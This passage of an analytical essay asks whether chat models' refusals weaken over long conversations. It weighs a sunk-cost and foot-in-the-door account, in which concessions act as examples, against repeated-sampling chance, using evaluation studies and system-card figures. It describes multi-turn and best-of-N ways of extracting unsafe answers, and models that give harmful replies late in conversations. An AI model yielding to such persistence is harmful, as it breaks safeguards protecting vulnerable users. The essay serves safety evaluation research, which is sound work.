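The last explanation, nearness to completion, doesn't depend on past spending. People may like to finish things, or they may see that a nearly finished project needs little more spending.

An experimenter can separate these explanations by changing who made the first choice, or by changing the cost of finishing while keeping past spending the same. Anyone should be more willing to finish a project when finishing costs less, so the last column below shows only the extra willingness that each cause would add.

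| Proposed cause | Someone else made the first choice | Less remains to be spent |
|---|---|---|
| Self-justification | Effect shrinks or disappears | No change |
| Losses hurt less as they grow | Effect remains if people feel the loss as their own | Effect shrinks, because there is less further pain to dull |
| Dislike of waste | Effect remains, perhaps weaker | No change, because quitting would waste the same amount |
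| Nearness to completion | No change | Effect grows |

Arkes and Blumer tried the first of these changes by describing the radar project as another company's. The share of people who would finish it fell from 85% to 64%, so being in charge made some difference. But only 5% would have started the same project from scratch, so most of the effect didn't depend on personal responsibility, and self-justification can't fully explain it.

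Dislike of waste has some more recent support. *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste*, a registered report (reviewers assessed the plan before the results were known), repeated three studies that Arkes published in 1996. Two replicated, and in one of those, participants rated minimizing waste as their most important reason.

The effect of nearness to completion is harder to isolate because it usually rises along with spending. Roth, Robbert and Straus (2014), in *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making*, describe a 1990 study by Howard Garland in which people became steadily more willing to fund a project as the share of the budget already spent rose. But a project that has used 90% of its budget also has only 10% left to spend. Several researchers have since argued that some reported sunk-cost effects are really completion effects.

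### How well the effect has held up

Roth and colleagues combined about 100 results from studies published between 1976 and 2013. On average, a sunk cost shifted decisions by 0.50 standard deviations. The effect was 0.58 for decisions about using something already paid for, such as a theatre ticket, and 0.44 for decisions about putting more money into a project. The difference between the two could easily be due to chance.

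The results varied far more from study to study than chance would explain, so the average is a poor guide to any one situation. Delay accounted for some of the variation. The longer ago people had paid for something, the less bound they felt to use it, which fits the fading effect at the theatre. With continuing projects, however, the effect grew with time, perhaps because people count the time as a further investment. Training in economics made no significant difference. Most of the studies used hypothetical scenarios, often with students.

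*Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) reviewed research on a wider range of causes of escalation. Doerflinger and colleagues report that the review found people escalate slightly more when they preferred the original option, but not by enough to explain the responsibility effect. The review also found no more escalation in studies where participants made the first decision themselves than in studies that assigned them one. Sleesman and colleagues took this lack of difference as evidence against the preference explanation. Doerflinger and colleagues note that it also poses a problem for self-justification, because people should feel more responsible for a choice they actually made.

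In *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, Martens and Orzen (2021) rebuilt Staw's task using the stricter standard methods of experimental economics. They separated bad news about an investment from an actual loss of money, which Staw's design had combined. People's response to bad news depended on whether it came with a financial loss and whether they had made the investment themselves. This suggests that failure alone is not enough to cause escalation, and that any escalation also depends on who made the investment and what it cost them.

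Other experiments have found no such effect. Roth and colleagues describe a computer game in which players paid to sail to islands and dig for treasure. When deciding whether to keep digging, most ignored what they had paid to get there. In Zambia, researchers sold households a water-purifying product at different prices and found no consistent sign that those who paid more used more of it. Roth and colleagues reply that buyers may not have been thinking much about the price, and that people feel less pressure to use a product they can store. Both points are reasonable, but they suggest that the effect depends on somebody drawing attention to the money.

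Some studies have found the reverse. Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2020, cited in Białek et al.) gave the same people hypothetical scenarios and a task with real decisions. The participants showed the usual sunk-cost effect in the scenarios, but in the task they invested less after a larger sunk cost. Mental budgets may also produce a reversal, because people who have spent more than they set aside can become less willing to continue, even when continuing would be profitable.

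The poker players in Doerflinger and colleagues' first experiment also folded more often the more cards they had already paid for. This is weaker evidence of a reversal because the price doubled with each card, from 10 points for the first to 160 for the fifth, so players who folded late may just have been refusing an expensive card.

Real companies seem to respond to sunk costs. UNSW BusinessThink's *How sunk costs affect firms’ investment decisions* reports that Marius Guenzel studied acquisitions by publicly held firms and found that sunk costs affected how likely a firm was to sell a business it had bought. However, companies have more reasons than students answering a questionnaire to continue an investment, and some of those reasons are sound.

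### When continuing is reasonable

*Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* argues that much of what psychologists call a fallacy is sensible behavior, because past spending often carries information about the future. It quotes the economists McAfee and colleagues, who showed in 2007 that the amount already spent is irrelevant only in the special case where the hazard of success (the chance of succeeding at a given moment, if success hasn't come yet) is exactly constant.

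If a bus comes every 30 minutes and you have been waiting for 25, it will arrive within the next five minutes, so you have a better reason to wait now than when you got to the stop. Past waiting can also be a reason to leave. If half the ponds in an area have no fish and the other half give you a 20% chance of a catch each hour, your chance in the first hour at a pond you know nothing about is 10%. After ten hours without a fish, you are probably at an empty pond, and your chance in the next hour is about 2%.

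A dollar auction with random bidders is a special case where Ben's chance of quitting never changes, so Ann learns nothing from having bid for so long.

Managers may also continue a project to protect their reputations. A manager who drops projects may look unreliable or disloyal, and may care more about that than about the money. Continuing can then be a sound choice for the manager even if it is wasteful for the organization. The essay gives the example of Concorde, the supersonic airliner that Britain and France kept funding even though the British government privately regarded it as a commercial disaster. Political and legal obstacles had made it nearly impossible for either government to withdraw.

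Changing course also has drawbacks. A new project has to be set up, and someone with little time left has less of it in which to benefit. A person who always switches to whatever looks best at the moment may never finish anything or learn how good the abandoned options were.

Staw's task doesn't exclude these reasons. A subject playing a financial officer may consider how changing direction would look, or may read five bad years as a sign that a division needs money. The radar question also has the completion problem. The poker game excludes these reasons better, because the cards determine the chance of winning and the opponent is a computer, so the player has no reason to save face in front of it.

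The theatre and frozen-dinner studies rule out more of the legitimate reasons for continuing than the other studies do. The price of a season ticket was set at random, so it gave buyers no information about the plays, unless they took the discount as a bad sign. Nobody had to pay to change plans, and other theatregoers had no reason to know what anyone had paid. The two frozen dinners were identical, so participants had nothing left to learn and no better option to switch to. These studies also produced some of the more modest effects, as one would expect if legitimate reasons for continuing inflate the larger ones.

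### Holding the future fixed

*Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* also describes one of the clearest designs, which comes from research on mice. Maestripieri and Alleva (1991) tested whether mothers defend a litter according to the care they have already given it or the number of pups they still have. Some mothers raised four pups and others raised eight. The researchers took four pups away from some of the mothers of eight, and a few hours later, on the eighth day, they put a strange male in with each family. The mothers who lost pups had cared for twice as many as the mothers of four, but now had the same number to protect. They defended their litters no more fiercely than the mothers of four did.

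A valid test in people needs the same structure. Two groups must face the same remaining cost, chance of success, reward and alternatives, and have the same information about them. Random assignment should determine which group has already spent more. Any difference in what the groups do next is then an effect of the spending, not of better terms, keener participants or something learned along the way.

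The same condition applies to a chat model that has made a concession. If the model has already printed half of a song, a request for the rest asks for less than a request for the whole song, just as the last $1 million was a smaller cost than the full $10 million. To show that the concession itself weakened the refusal, a researcher would have to compare conversations where the model conceded earlier with conversations where it didn't, and the model would need to have the same thing left to grant or refuse in both.

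## The case that each concession makes the next more likely

The dollar auction is an awkward model for a chat because the bidder who keeps going is also the one who gives in to the pressure, while in a chat the user keeps going and the model gives in. The foot-in-the-door effect from social psychology is the best human parallel for the view that a model's concessions wear down its later refusals. The effect is that agreeing to a small request can make people more likely to agree to a larger one later.

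### The foot in the door

Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser reported the effect in 1966. In their first experiment, a caller asked women in Palo Alto, California, whether five or six men could spend two hours in their homes, going through the cupboards to list every household product. Of the women who heard only this request, 22% agreed, compared with 53% of those who had answered a few questions about soap on the phone three days earlier.

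Two other groups of women also received an earlier call. In one, the women agreed to answer the soap questions but the caller never asked them, and 33% later agreed to the visit. In the other, the women only listened to a description of the organization, and 28% agreed to the visit. An earlier friendly call therefore did little by itself.

In the second experiment, the large request was to put a big, ugly "Drive Carefully" sign on the front lawn. About two weeks earlier, a different experimenter had visited most of the homes with one of four small requests.

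| Earlier small request | Agreed to the large sign |
|---|---|
| None | 17% |
| Display a small sign about safe driving | 76% |
| Sign a petition about safe driving | 48% |
| Display a small sign about keeping California beautiful | 48% |
| Sign a petition about keeping California beautiful | 47% |

Surprisingly, the petition in the last row nearly tripled the rate of agreement, even though it had nothing to do with driving or signs and someone else had brought it round. Freedman and Fraser suggested that people who have helped once start to see themselves as the kind of person who does such things.

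Later studies found much smaller effects. *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* (1984), a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies), put the correlation between the technique and later agreement at 0.17, even under the best conditions. If about half of all people agree, that means roughly 58% agree with the small request first and 42% without it. The 1966 results correspond to correlations of about 0.3 for the soap questions and 0.6 for the matching signs. According to *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later*, no study since has found an effect as large as the original. The paper also reports a direct replication in two countries, in which the technique worked in Ukraine but not in Poland in 2003, and had no significant effect in either in 2013.

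The meta-analysis also found that the technique needs a prosocial topic, such as road safety. Most requests that chat models refuse are not prosocial, so the human results give little reason to expect a large effect in models. They are more useful as clues to the cause.

### Consistency instead of cost

A sunk-cost effect requires an earlier cost. The theatregoers had paid for their tickets and the penny-auction bidders had lost their fees, but the women in Palo Alto had only spent a few minutes talking about soap, so they had no loss to recover or failing project to rescue. If the earlier call led them to let the men in, it was probably because refusing would have been inconsistent with what they had just done.

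This explanation is usually called self-perception, the idea that people work out what they are like partly by watching what they do. It is close to Staw's self-justification, since both depend on the earlier act being one's own. Unlike self-justification, though, it doesn't require a bad outcome to excuse, so it applies just as well when the first request went fine.

If sunk costs were the cause, a more demanding first request should produce more agreement later, but the 1984 meta-analysis found no such relationship. This is also a problem for self-perception theory, because people should infer more about themselves from doing a bigger favor. The meta-analysis concluded that the theory was seriously flawed, and Dolinski (2009) reported further results that challenge it. Burger (1999), in *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure*, concluded that several processes work at once, including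 self-perception, commitment, a wish to be consistent and resistance to pressure. Some of these increase compliance and others reduce it, which may be why the effect is inconsistent.

### The model's own replies as examples

The argument about models doesn't need any of these psychological processes. It rests on the way language models use examples.

If a developer puts several questions and answers in a particular style before the real question, a language model tends to continue in that style, without any further training. A chat transcript has the same layout of alternating requests and replies, so the assistant's earlier replies serve as examples of how it answers this user. If those replies include a concession, another concession is a more natural continuation than it would be after a series of firm refusals.

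Salmani and Lewis suspected that an effect of this kind was behind the decline they measured in long conversations. Their best evidence is that the model's replies kept getting worse even as their classifier judged more of the simulated user's messages to be safe. After the first 15 or 20 exchanges, the share of user messages judged safe was around half or higher for much of the time. If each reply depended only on the message just before it, the model's replies should have become safer too.

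That suggests something in the history matters, though not necessarily the concessions. Salmani and Lewis point out that a message the classifier accepts can still pursue the harmful goal indirectly. For example, "And what comes after that?" looks harmless on its own. The model could also be responding to the user's earlier messages.

A toy calculation shows how strongly the examples in a transcript might influence the next reply. Suppose the transcript could come from a strict assistant, which concedes 5% of the time, or a lenient one, which concedes 50% of the time. Suppose also that the odds are nine to one in favor of the strict assistant before any replies. Each reply then changes the odds according to Bayes' rule.

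| Replies so far | Chance that the assistant is lenient | Chance that the next reply is a concession |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 9.5% |
| One concession | 53% | 29% |
| Two concessions | 92% | 46% |
| One concession, then one refusal | 37% | 22% |
| One refusal | 6% | 7.5% |
| Three refusals | 2% | 5.7% |

In the table, one concession triples the chance of the next. The numbers are invented, and a real model doesn't have to do a calculation like this. But a system that predicts text well has to behave roughly as if it did, because transcripts that contain one concession are more likely to contain another.

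### Why an earlier refusal should protect

The lower rows of the table follow from the same reasoning. A refusal is also an example, and it makes another refusal more likely. A user who has been refused three times in a row should therefore be less likely to succeed than one who opens a conversation with the same request.

With these numbers, a refusal protects the model less than a concession weakens it. Both kinds of assistant refuse often, so a refusal does little to tell them apart, while a concession is ten times as likely to come from the lenient kind. On this view, persistence alone doesn't wear a model down. Each refusal makes later success slightly less likely, and the main risk is the first small concession.

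The human evidence on refusals is mixed. In *To comply or not comply*, a telephone experiment, 30 people were first asked to answer eight questions, a request almost anyone would grant. Another 32 were first asked to answer 50, a request almost anyone would refuse. A different organization then asked both groups to answer 30 questions. Compared with people who heard only this last request, those who had granted the small one agreed more often and those who had refused the large one agreed less often. The examples account predicts the same pattern for models.

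But refusing one request can also make people more likely to agree to the next. In the door-in-the-face technique, the requester asks for something outrageous, accepts the refusal and then asks for something smaller. *50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy* found that this slightly raises agreement, with a correlation of 0.14 for what people say they will do and 0.08 for what they actually do. The usual explanation is that the requester seems to have made a concession, and people feel they should make one in return. The 1984 meta-analysis found that the technique works only when the second request follows quickly, as it nearly always does in a chat. A model trained on human writing could have picked up this habit, in which case refusing the first request would not protect it against a more modest one.

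A partial answer can serve as an example of granting a request or of declining one. OpenAI trains its recent models to give "safe completions", which can mean a general or partial answer in place of a flat refusal. A model that summarizes a song but declines to print the lyrics has granted part of the request and shown where it stops. If the summary works mainly as an example of granting, this style of training makes later concessions more likely in long conversations, but if it works mainly as an example of stopping, it may protect as well as a refusal does. The examples account doesn't settle which, so anyone testing it has to measure the effect of each kind of partial answer separately.

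### What OpenAI has reported about long conversations

In August 2025, after cases of people using ChatGPT during acute mental health crises, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most*. In it, the company acknowledged that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges, and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, a model might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but after many messages give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented.

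People who think each concession makes the next more likely can reasonably cite this statement, but it doesn't identify a cause. In the example, the conversation went on for a long time, but the model needn't have made a small concession before the large one.

In October 2025, The Decoder reported OpenAI's claim that its updated model was more than 95% reliable even in longer and harder conversations. In the system card for GPT-5.1 that November (the safety report that accompanies a new model), OpenAI said its offline tests typically used very long conversations that already contained bad replies from earlier models, and described these as closer to a worst case. The choice suggests that OpenAI expects earlier bad replies to make the next one harder to get right. To show that they do, the company would need to run the same conversations with good replies in their place and publish both results.

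In 2026 OpenAI's system cards began to cover conversations that develop as the test runs. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes simulated users who talk to the model about mental health, emotional reliance or self-harm and adapt to its answers. This is an improvement on a fixed script, because a concession can now lead the user to press further. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives the share of the model's messages that kept to policy:

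| Topic | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 75.3% | 97.5% | 98.5% | 98.1% |
| Emotional reliance | 85.7% | 95.3% | 98.5% | 98.1% |
| Self-harm | 90.4% | 95.5% | 97.7% | 93.7% |

(All four are the "thinking" versions, which reason before they answer.)

OpenAI built the tests around cases that its models had handled badly, so the failure rates are much higher than in ordinary use. The bigger difficulty is that each figure is a safe-response rate pooled over every turn. If each conversation had 20 replies, GPT-5.5's 93.7% on self-harm could mean that about 6% of conversations went wrong from start to finish, or that every conversation had at least one bad reply. The bad replies could all come at the beginning or all at the end. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship, on all three topics,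 but a higher pooled rate doesn't show whether the later turns are still the weak ones.

The same cards report a second test, in which automated attackers try to get harmful help over several turns and adapt as they go. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gave the attacker a budget of n attempts and counted the model as successful only if it avoided unsafe help in all n. This standard is sensible for security because an attacker may need only one success, but the model's score, like the cumulative failure rate, can only get worse as n grows. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) adds that a large budget also tests the grader, which has to judge every attempt correctly, and calls its results "directional rather than definitive".

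The same long conversation history that might carry a concession forward can also give the model grounds to refuse. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reported that new training had improved safe responses in long conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. (It gave no starting rates, so the 50% could be a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.) The training taught the model to notice when something said earlier changes the meaning of a later request. For example, an ordinary question about medicine doses becomes alarming after an hour of talk about despair.

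### Three predictions

If concessions act as examples, the hazard of failure should rise with the number of concessions already in the conversation. Failure here has to mean granting the request in full, because otherwise the first concession would count as a failure and end the observation. Among conversations that reach turn six without a failure, for example, the failure rate at that turn should be highest for those with two concessions, lower for those with one, and lowest for those with none.

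This prediction could also come true because the model grants some requests more readily than others, which is the same problem as with the keenest bidders. Suppose concessions had no influence, but a tenth of all requests were ones the model grants half the time and the rest were ones it grants 5% of the time. Sorting the conversations by their earlier replies would then produce exactly the percentages in the toy table, because the requests that had already drawn a concession would mostly be the easy ones.

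Editing the transcripts can distinguish the two explanations. An experimenter can take the conversations with one concession, replace that reply with a refusal, and have the model answer the next request again. With the toy numbers, the chance of another concession should drop from 29% to 7.5% if the first was acting as an example, but stay at 29% if the requests simply differed. Some experimenters have also done the reverse, inserting a concession that the model never made.

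Deleting a half-printed song would also change how much the user is still asking for, so a better test would delete a concession about one song and then ask for a different song. In the foot-in-the-door research, people who had signed a petition about California's beauty were more likely to agree to a sign about driving. If replies work as examples of how the assistant behaves in general, a concession on the first song should likewise make a concession on the second more likely.

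The third prediction is that length alone has little effect on refusals. The model should refuse a request for the full lyrics about as often after twenty turns about cooking as it does at the start of a conversation. A strict assistant and a lenient one would both have answered the cooking questions, so those answers don't indicate which one is replying. If the cooking conversation weakens refusals as much as a string of concessions does, the examples account is wrong or at least incomplete. A more likely cause would then be one that Salmani and Lewis also raise, which is that developers do most of their safety training on short, single requests, so a long conversation on any subject takes the model away from the conditions in which it learned to refuse.

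## The case that repeated requests only give chance more tries

A user who gets a forbidden answer on the twentieth attempt may have just asked often enough, without wearing down the model's refusals. On this view, the model has the same small chance of giving that answer every time, regardless of how often it has already refused. It would resemble the random bidder in the dollar auction, whose chance of quitting never changes.

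### Twenty tries at 3%

Suppose a model has a 3% chance of failing at each turn. It gets through twenty turns safely with probability 0.97^20, or about 0.54. The chance of at least one failure is therefore 46%, though the model is exactly as firm at the end as it was at the start. With a constant chance p, the cumulative failure rate after n tries is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Number of tries | 1% per try | 3% per try | 5% per try |
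|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 3% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 14% | 23% |
| 20 | 18% | 46% | 64% |
| 50 | 39% | 78% | 92% |
| 100 | 63% | 95% | 99% |

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in safety evaluation, plots curves for these three chances. It labels the curves hypothetical because real attempts may depend on one another. Twenty near-copies of a request, twenty separate rewordings and twenty attempts that each react to the one before would give different curves.

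The 46% is the chance, before the first request, that the model will comply at least once in twenty tries. After nineteen refusals, the chance that it complies with the next request is still 3%. But people probably save and share the conversations in which the model eventually complied, and those transcripts show many refusals followed by compliance. They would look as if repeated pressure had worn the model down even if the chance of compliance never changed.

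### Who assumes a fixed chance

Studies that measure models by repeated sampling often make this assumption. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, give each harmful request its own fixed chance of success and treat every attempt as an independent draw. They add that N attempts in parallel are equivalent to N in sequence. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) also treats repeated answers to identical prompts as independent draws with a fixed probability.

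Attempts can reasonably be treated as independent, with a fixed chance of compliance, when each one starts a new conversation. None of this work claims that successive turns of one conversation are independent, which would be a bold claim because the model has a different input at each turn. Within a conversation, the fixed chance is better used as a null hypothesis that the data must rule out before anyone attributes compliance to accumulated pressure.

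The chance explanation also gives evaluators a reason to count tries carefully. *Glasseek* (2026), a study of AI agents that search for information, discusses a test procedure that restarts an agent whenever it runs out of turns. The restarts raise the agent's score even though no single attempt improves, so the study calls for giving every system the same total budget. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that success rates against refusals also depend partly on how many tries the tester allowed. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that many comparisons of such rates are between unlike things.

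### When requests have different chances

The fixed chance can differ between requests. Suppose 20% of conversations have a 15% chance of failing at each turn and the other 80% never fail. At turn one, the pooled hazard, or the chance of failure across all conversations that haven't yet failed, is 20% of 15%, or 3%. By turn eleven, only about a fifth of the conversations that can fail have not yet done so. They make up 4.7% of the remaining conversations, so the pooled hazard is 4.7% of 15%, or 0.7%.

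| Turn | Hazard if all conversations have a 3% chance | Cumulative failure rate | Hazard in the mixed group | Cumulative failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 3% | 3.0% | 3% |
| 6 | 3% | 17% | 1.5% | 12% |
| 11 | 3% | 28% | 0.7% | 17% |
| 20 | 3% | 46% | 0.2% | 19% |

No conversation in the mixed group has changed. The fragile ones have dropped out of the count, as the bidders who quit early did in the auction.

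A flat pooled hazard can therefore hide real erosion. For the pooled hazard to stay at 3% in this example, the fragile conversations' chance of failing would have to rise from 15% at turn one to 24% at turn four and 76% at turn seven, to make up for their shrinking numbers. After that, so few fragile conversations would be left that the pooled hazard would have to drop even if all of them failed at turn eight.

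*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) reports differences of this kind in repeated attempts at 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful prompts. For any one problem or prompt, the data followed the formula above, so the chance of having had no success yet shrank by about the same factor with each extra try. The average over all of them improved much more slowly, because a small share had a tiny chance of success on each try. Llama 3 8B complied at least once with every harmful prompt, which left no such group of prompts that rarely succeeded, and its average climbed faster than the other models'.

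The good fit for single problems isn't evidence about conversations, because the attempts were separate and an earlier one couldn't influence a later one.

### Asking again from scratch

The chance that repeating a request succeeds by luck depends on how often a model answers an identical request differently. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, measured this while preparing an experiment on whether refusing a large request changes the answer to a smaller one. Jordan sent 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets to six commercial models, once each and with no preceding request. Jordan then sent every refused prompt, except those in the openly harmful category, four more times to the model that had refused it, each time in a new conversation.

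Two judge models from other companies labelled the replies. A reply counted only if both judges agreed, and a prompt counted only if at least three of its four replies did. These are the shares of prompts that got a mixture of refusals and other replies:

| Model | Prompts counted | Mixed results |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 462 | 1.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 833 | 9.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 297 | 10.1% |
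| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1,311 | 11.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 336 | 11.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 702 | 15.0% |

For most prompts, then, asking again changed nothing. But the figures depend heavily on how one handles replies that the judges disagreed about, since those are mostly the borderline ones. Under the loosest rule, the share of mixed results rises to between 21.8% and 34.5%, depending on the model. Jordan advises treating the percentages as orders of magnitude and not using them to rank the models.

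Four tries are also too few to show that a refusal is solid. A model that answers a prompt half the time has a one-in-sixteen chance of refusing it four times in a row. If every prompt had a 3% chance of getting an answer, about 11% of prompts would show mixed results in four tries, which is close to what Jordan found for most of the models. The same figure could also arise if a few prompts got very inconsistent responses and the rest were always refused or always answered.

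Another of Jordan's results helps to decide between these possibilities. When the models later got the mixed prompts once more as cold requests, they complied with 23.1%. That is well below the 42.3% in the retries, as one would expect after selecting prompts that had just succeeded by luck, but it is far above 3%, so those prompts really were easier than the rest. Chance appears to matter mainly for a minority of requests.

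Some refusals don't depend on chance in the model's reply, because the model never writes one. In Jordan's first pass, a separate filter run by the provider stopped 794 of the prompts sent to Opus 5, while the model itself refused 790. Jordan left the filter's decisions out of the retries. Some models' replies also vary less than others'. In Jordan's main experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol gave word-for-word identical final replies in 23% of the pairs that could be compared, while most of the models did so in under 1%.

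### Seeds, temperatures and hidden reasoning

Larsen's tests of four open models show that how much chance affects the result depends on the sampling settings. With Llama 3.1 8B, the share of harmful requests whose label changed between random seeds rose from 5.1% at temperature zero to 23.6% at temperature one. A single reply at temperature one matched the verdict from repeated sampling about 90% of the time. The odds on each try are therefore fixed only for given settings, and a company that changes its default temperature changes them.

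More variation doesn't necessarily mean more failures. Compliance was lowest, at 3.0%, at temperature one, perhaps because the replies were less coherent. Some of the variation also came from the judges. When Larsen used a different model to label the same Llama replies, the share of requests with inconsistent labels fell from 32% to 27%.

*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) measured the variation that remains at temperature zero. When the researchers repeated a run, only 12% to 58% of replies came out identical. Numerical rounding varies with the batch of requests the server processes together, which can change the token chosen when two are nearly tied. Between 1.0% and 4.3% of the refusal verdicts flipped, but flips in one direction nearly cancelled those in the other, so an average over many prompts can look steady while individual results change.

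For models that reason before they answer, much of the randomness in whether they refuse seems to arise during the reasoning. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) had four models write several separate chains of reasoning for each prompt, then sampled several answers from each chain. Refusal varied much less among answers from the same chain than among answers from different chains for the same prompt, so the reasoning largely settled the outcome. If earlier replies in a conversation constrain later ones in a similar way, repeating a request in the same conversation gives chance much less room to change the outcome than starting a new conversation does. This is only a hint, because earlier replies are not the same thing as a reasoning chain.

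### Forecasting failures too rare to see

An ordinary test will miss a failure that is rare enough. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) makes this point about prompts that show no failures after a few samples. Even after twenty replies without a failure, the true failure rate could still be nearly 14%, at the usual 5% significance level. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps* found that models that looked alike after three or fewer samples per prompt could differ substantially after more. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), repeated runs of a fixed set of prompts failed 6.8% of the time at temperature 0.7 and 7.6% at temperature 1.

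Researchers have therefore tried to predict rare failures from small samples. Feng and colleagues made 100 attempts at each request to estimate how the chance of failure varies between requests. They then predicted the share of requests that would produce at least one failure in 1,000 attempts. Their predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method.

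Their model describes the spread of chances with a beta distribution, a flexible curve with two parameters, α and β. Under that model the pooled hazard at attempt t works out as

α / (α + β + t − 1).

With α = 0.4 and β = 4, which Feng and colleagues use in a simulation, the hazard is 9.1% at the first attempt, 3.0% at the tenth and 0.4% at the hundredth. Each request has the same chance of succeeding on every attempt. The hazard falls only because the easy requests succeed early, leaving the harder ones.

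Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, asked how a developer who tests a model on 900 different queries can predict how bad the worst of 90,000 will be. They estimated each query's chance of producing the unwanted behaviour, which was often below 1% but not zero. They took the ten highest chances, fitted a line to how these grew with the number of queries, and extended it. Their predictions for misuse at a hundred times the size of the test were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. Because the line depends on only ten queries, an unlucky test set can skew it. The method also assumes that real users send the same kinds of queries as the testers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) likewise uses the estimated risks of individual queries to predict the worst one in a larger set.

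These forecasts are fairly accurate without a term for refusals weakening under repeated requests, so much of the failure at scale can be explained without that effect. But they all concern separate samples, and they could be exactly right about those even if repeated requests within a conversation work differently.

### Why unreliable conversations are more than noise

The best-known attempt to separate luck from decline within conversations deals with ordinary tasks rather than refusals. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested 15 models on tasks such as writing code and solving arithmetic problems. A model either got the whole instruction at once or got it from a simulated user one piece per turn. The researchers ran each instruction ten times in each form, more than 200,000 conversations in all. Scores were 39% lower on average when the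 instruction came in pieces.

They split the loss into two parts. *Aptitude* is a model's 90th-percentile score across runs of the same instruction, or roughly how well it does on a good run. *Unreliability* is the gap between its 90th- and 10th-percentile scores, or how much worse it does on a bad run. Aptitude fell by 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%. The models could still do most of the tasks, but much less consistently.

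The outcome varied widely between runs of the same instruction, which fits poorly with the luck explanation, because a constant amount of noise at each turn would make the runs more alike. Imagine a conversation with five steps, each of which has an even chance of going right. If every step is a separate coin toss, most conversations end with two or three steps right. If the first step decides all the others, half the conversations end with five right and half with none. The average is the same in both cases, but the runs differ far more when earlier steps control later ones.

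Laban and colleagues found signs of this second pattern. The models tended to propose a full answer too early, fill in missing details with guesses and then rely on that answer in later turns. Turning down the randomness didn't fix the problem. With everything at temperature zero, GPT-4o's unreliability was 2.8 points when it got the whole instruction at once and 29.7 when it got the instruction in pieces. They explain that a single different token in an early turn can change the rest of the conversation, because small differences stay in the conversation and grow as later turns build on them.

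One comparison by Laban and colleagues comes close to testing a request that opens a new conversation against one made in a continued conversation. In some runs, the simulated user gave the task in pieces over several turns, then restated all the pieces together at the end. GPT-4o then scored 76.6, compared with 90.9 when the same list of pieces opened a new conversation. For GPT-4o mini, the scores were 66.5 and 84.4. The model had the same information in both cases, so something about the earlier turns lowered the scores. Laban and colleagues therefore advise users whose conversation has gone badly to start a new one. On a translation task, however, where the model could handle each new pair of sentences separately, the two models they tested did about as well when given the text in pieces as when given it all at once.

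Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, instead attribute the lost performance to a gap between what the user means and how the model interprets it. They report that a method aimed at this gap recovers much of the loss. If they are right, the models are less erratic than they look, but their replies still depend on the conversation history.

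Answers can also vary too little across retries within a conversation. *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2025) looked at questions that a model trained on single-turn problems got wrong five turns in a row. In nearly 70% of these cases, the model gave the same wrong answer each time, so the user got something closer to one draw than five. The conversation may not cause the repetition, however, since a model with a firm mistaken belief would also give the same answer in five new conversations.

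This makes it hard to assume that the turns of a conversation are independent, but it doesn't show that refusals erode. Earlier turns could make later refusals either less likely or more likely. A model that sticks to its first wrong answer may also stick to its first refusal.

### What the fixed chance predicts

If repeated requests only add opportunities for a chance failure, six attempts in six new conversations should produce at least one failure as often as six attempts in one long conversation. The requests must match word for word so that neither set is easier. More failures in the long conversation would suggest erosion. Fewer would mean that earlier refusals make later failures less likely, as the examples account predicts.

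Earlier concessions should also have no effect when the request is held fixed, so replacing a concession in the transcript with a refusal would not change the chance of failure at the next turn.

The last prediction is that the hazard, the chance that the next try succeeds after all earlier ones have failed, should stay level for a single request and fall for a mixture of requests with different fixed chances. No such mixture can make it rise. A falling hazard is therefore compatible with luck alone, with models that get firmer, and even with some erosion. A hazard that clearly rises while users repeat the same request would rule out a fixed chance.

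## Whether the risk of an unsafe answer rises as a conversation goes on

If a model had the same chance of failing at every turn, its replies would be as safe at the end of a conversation as at the start. In the long conversations that Salmani and Lewis recorded, the replies at the end were much less safe. That is hard to reconcile with a fixed chance, but it doesn't show that earlier concessions led to later ones, or even that the refusals weakened before they first failed.

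### Fifty-one replies to a persistent user

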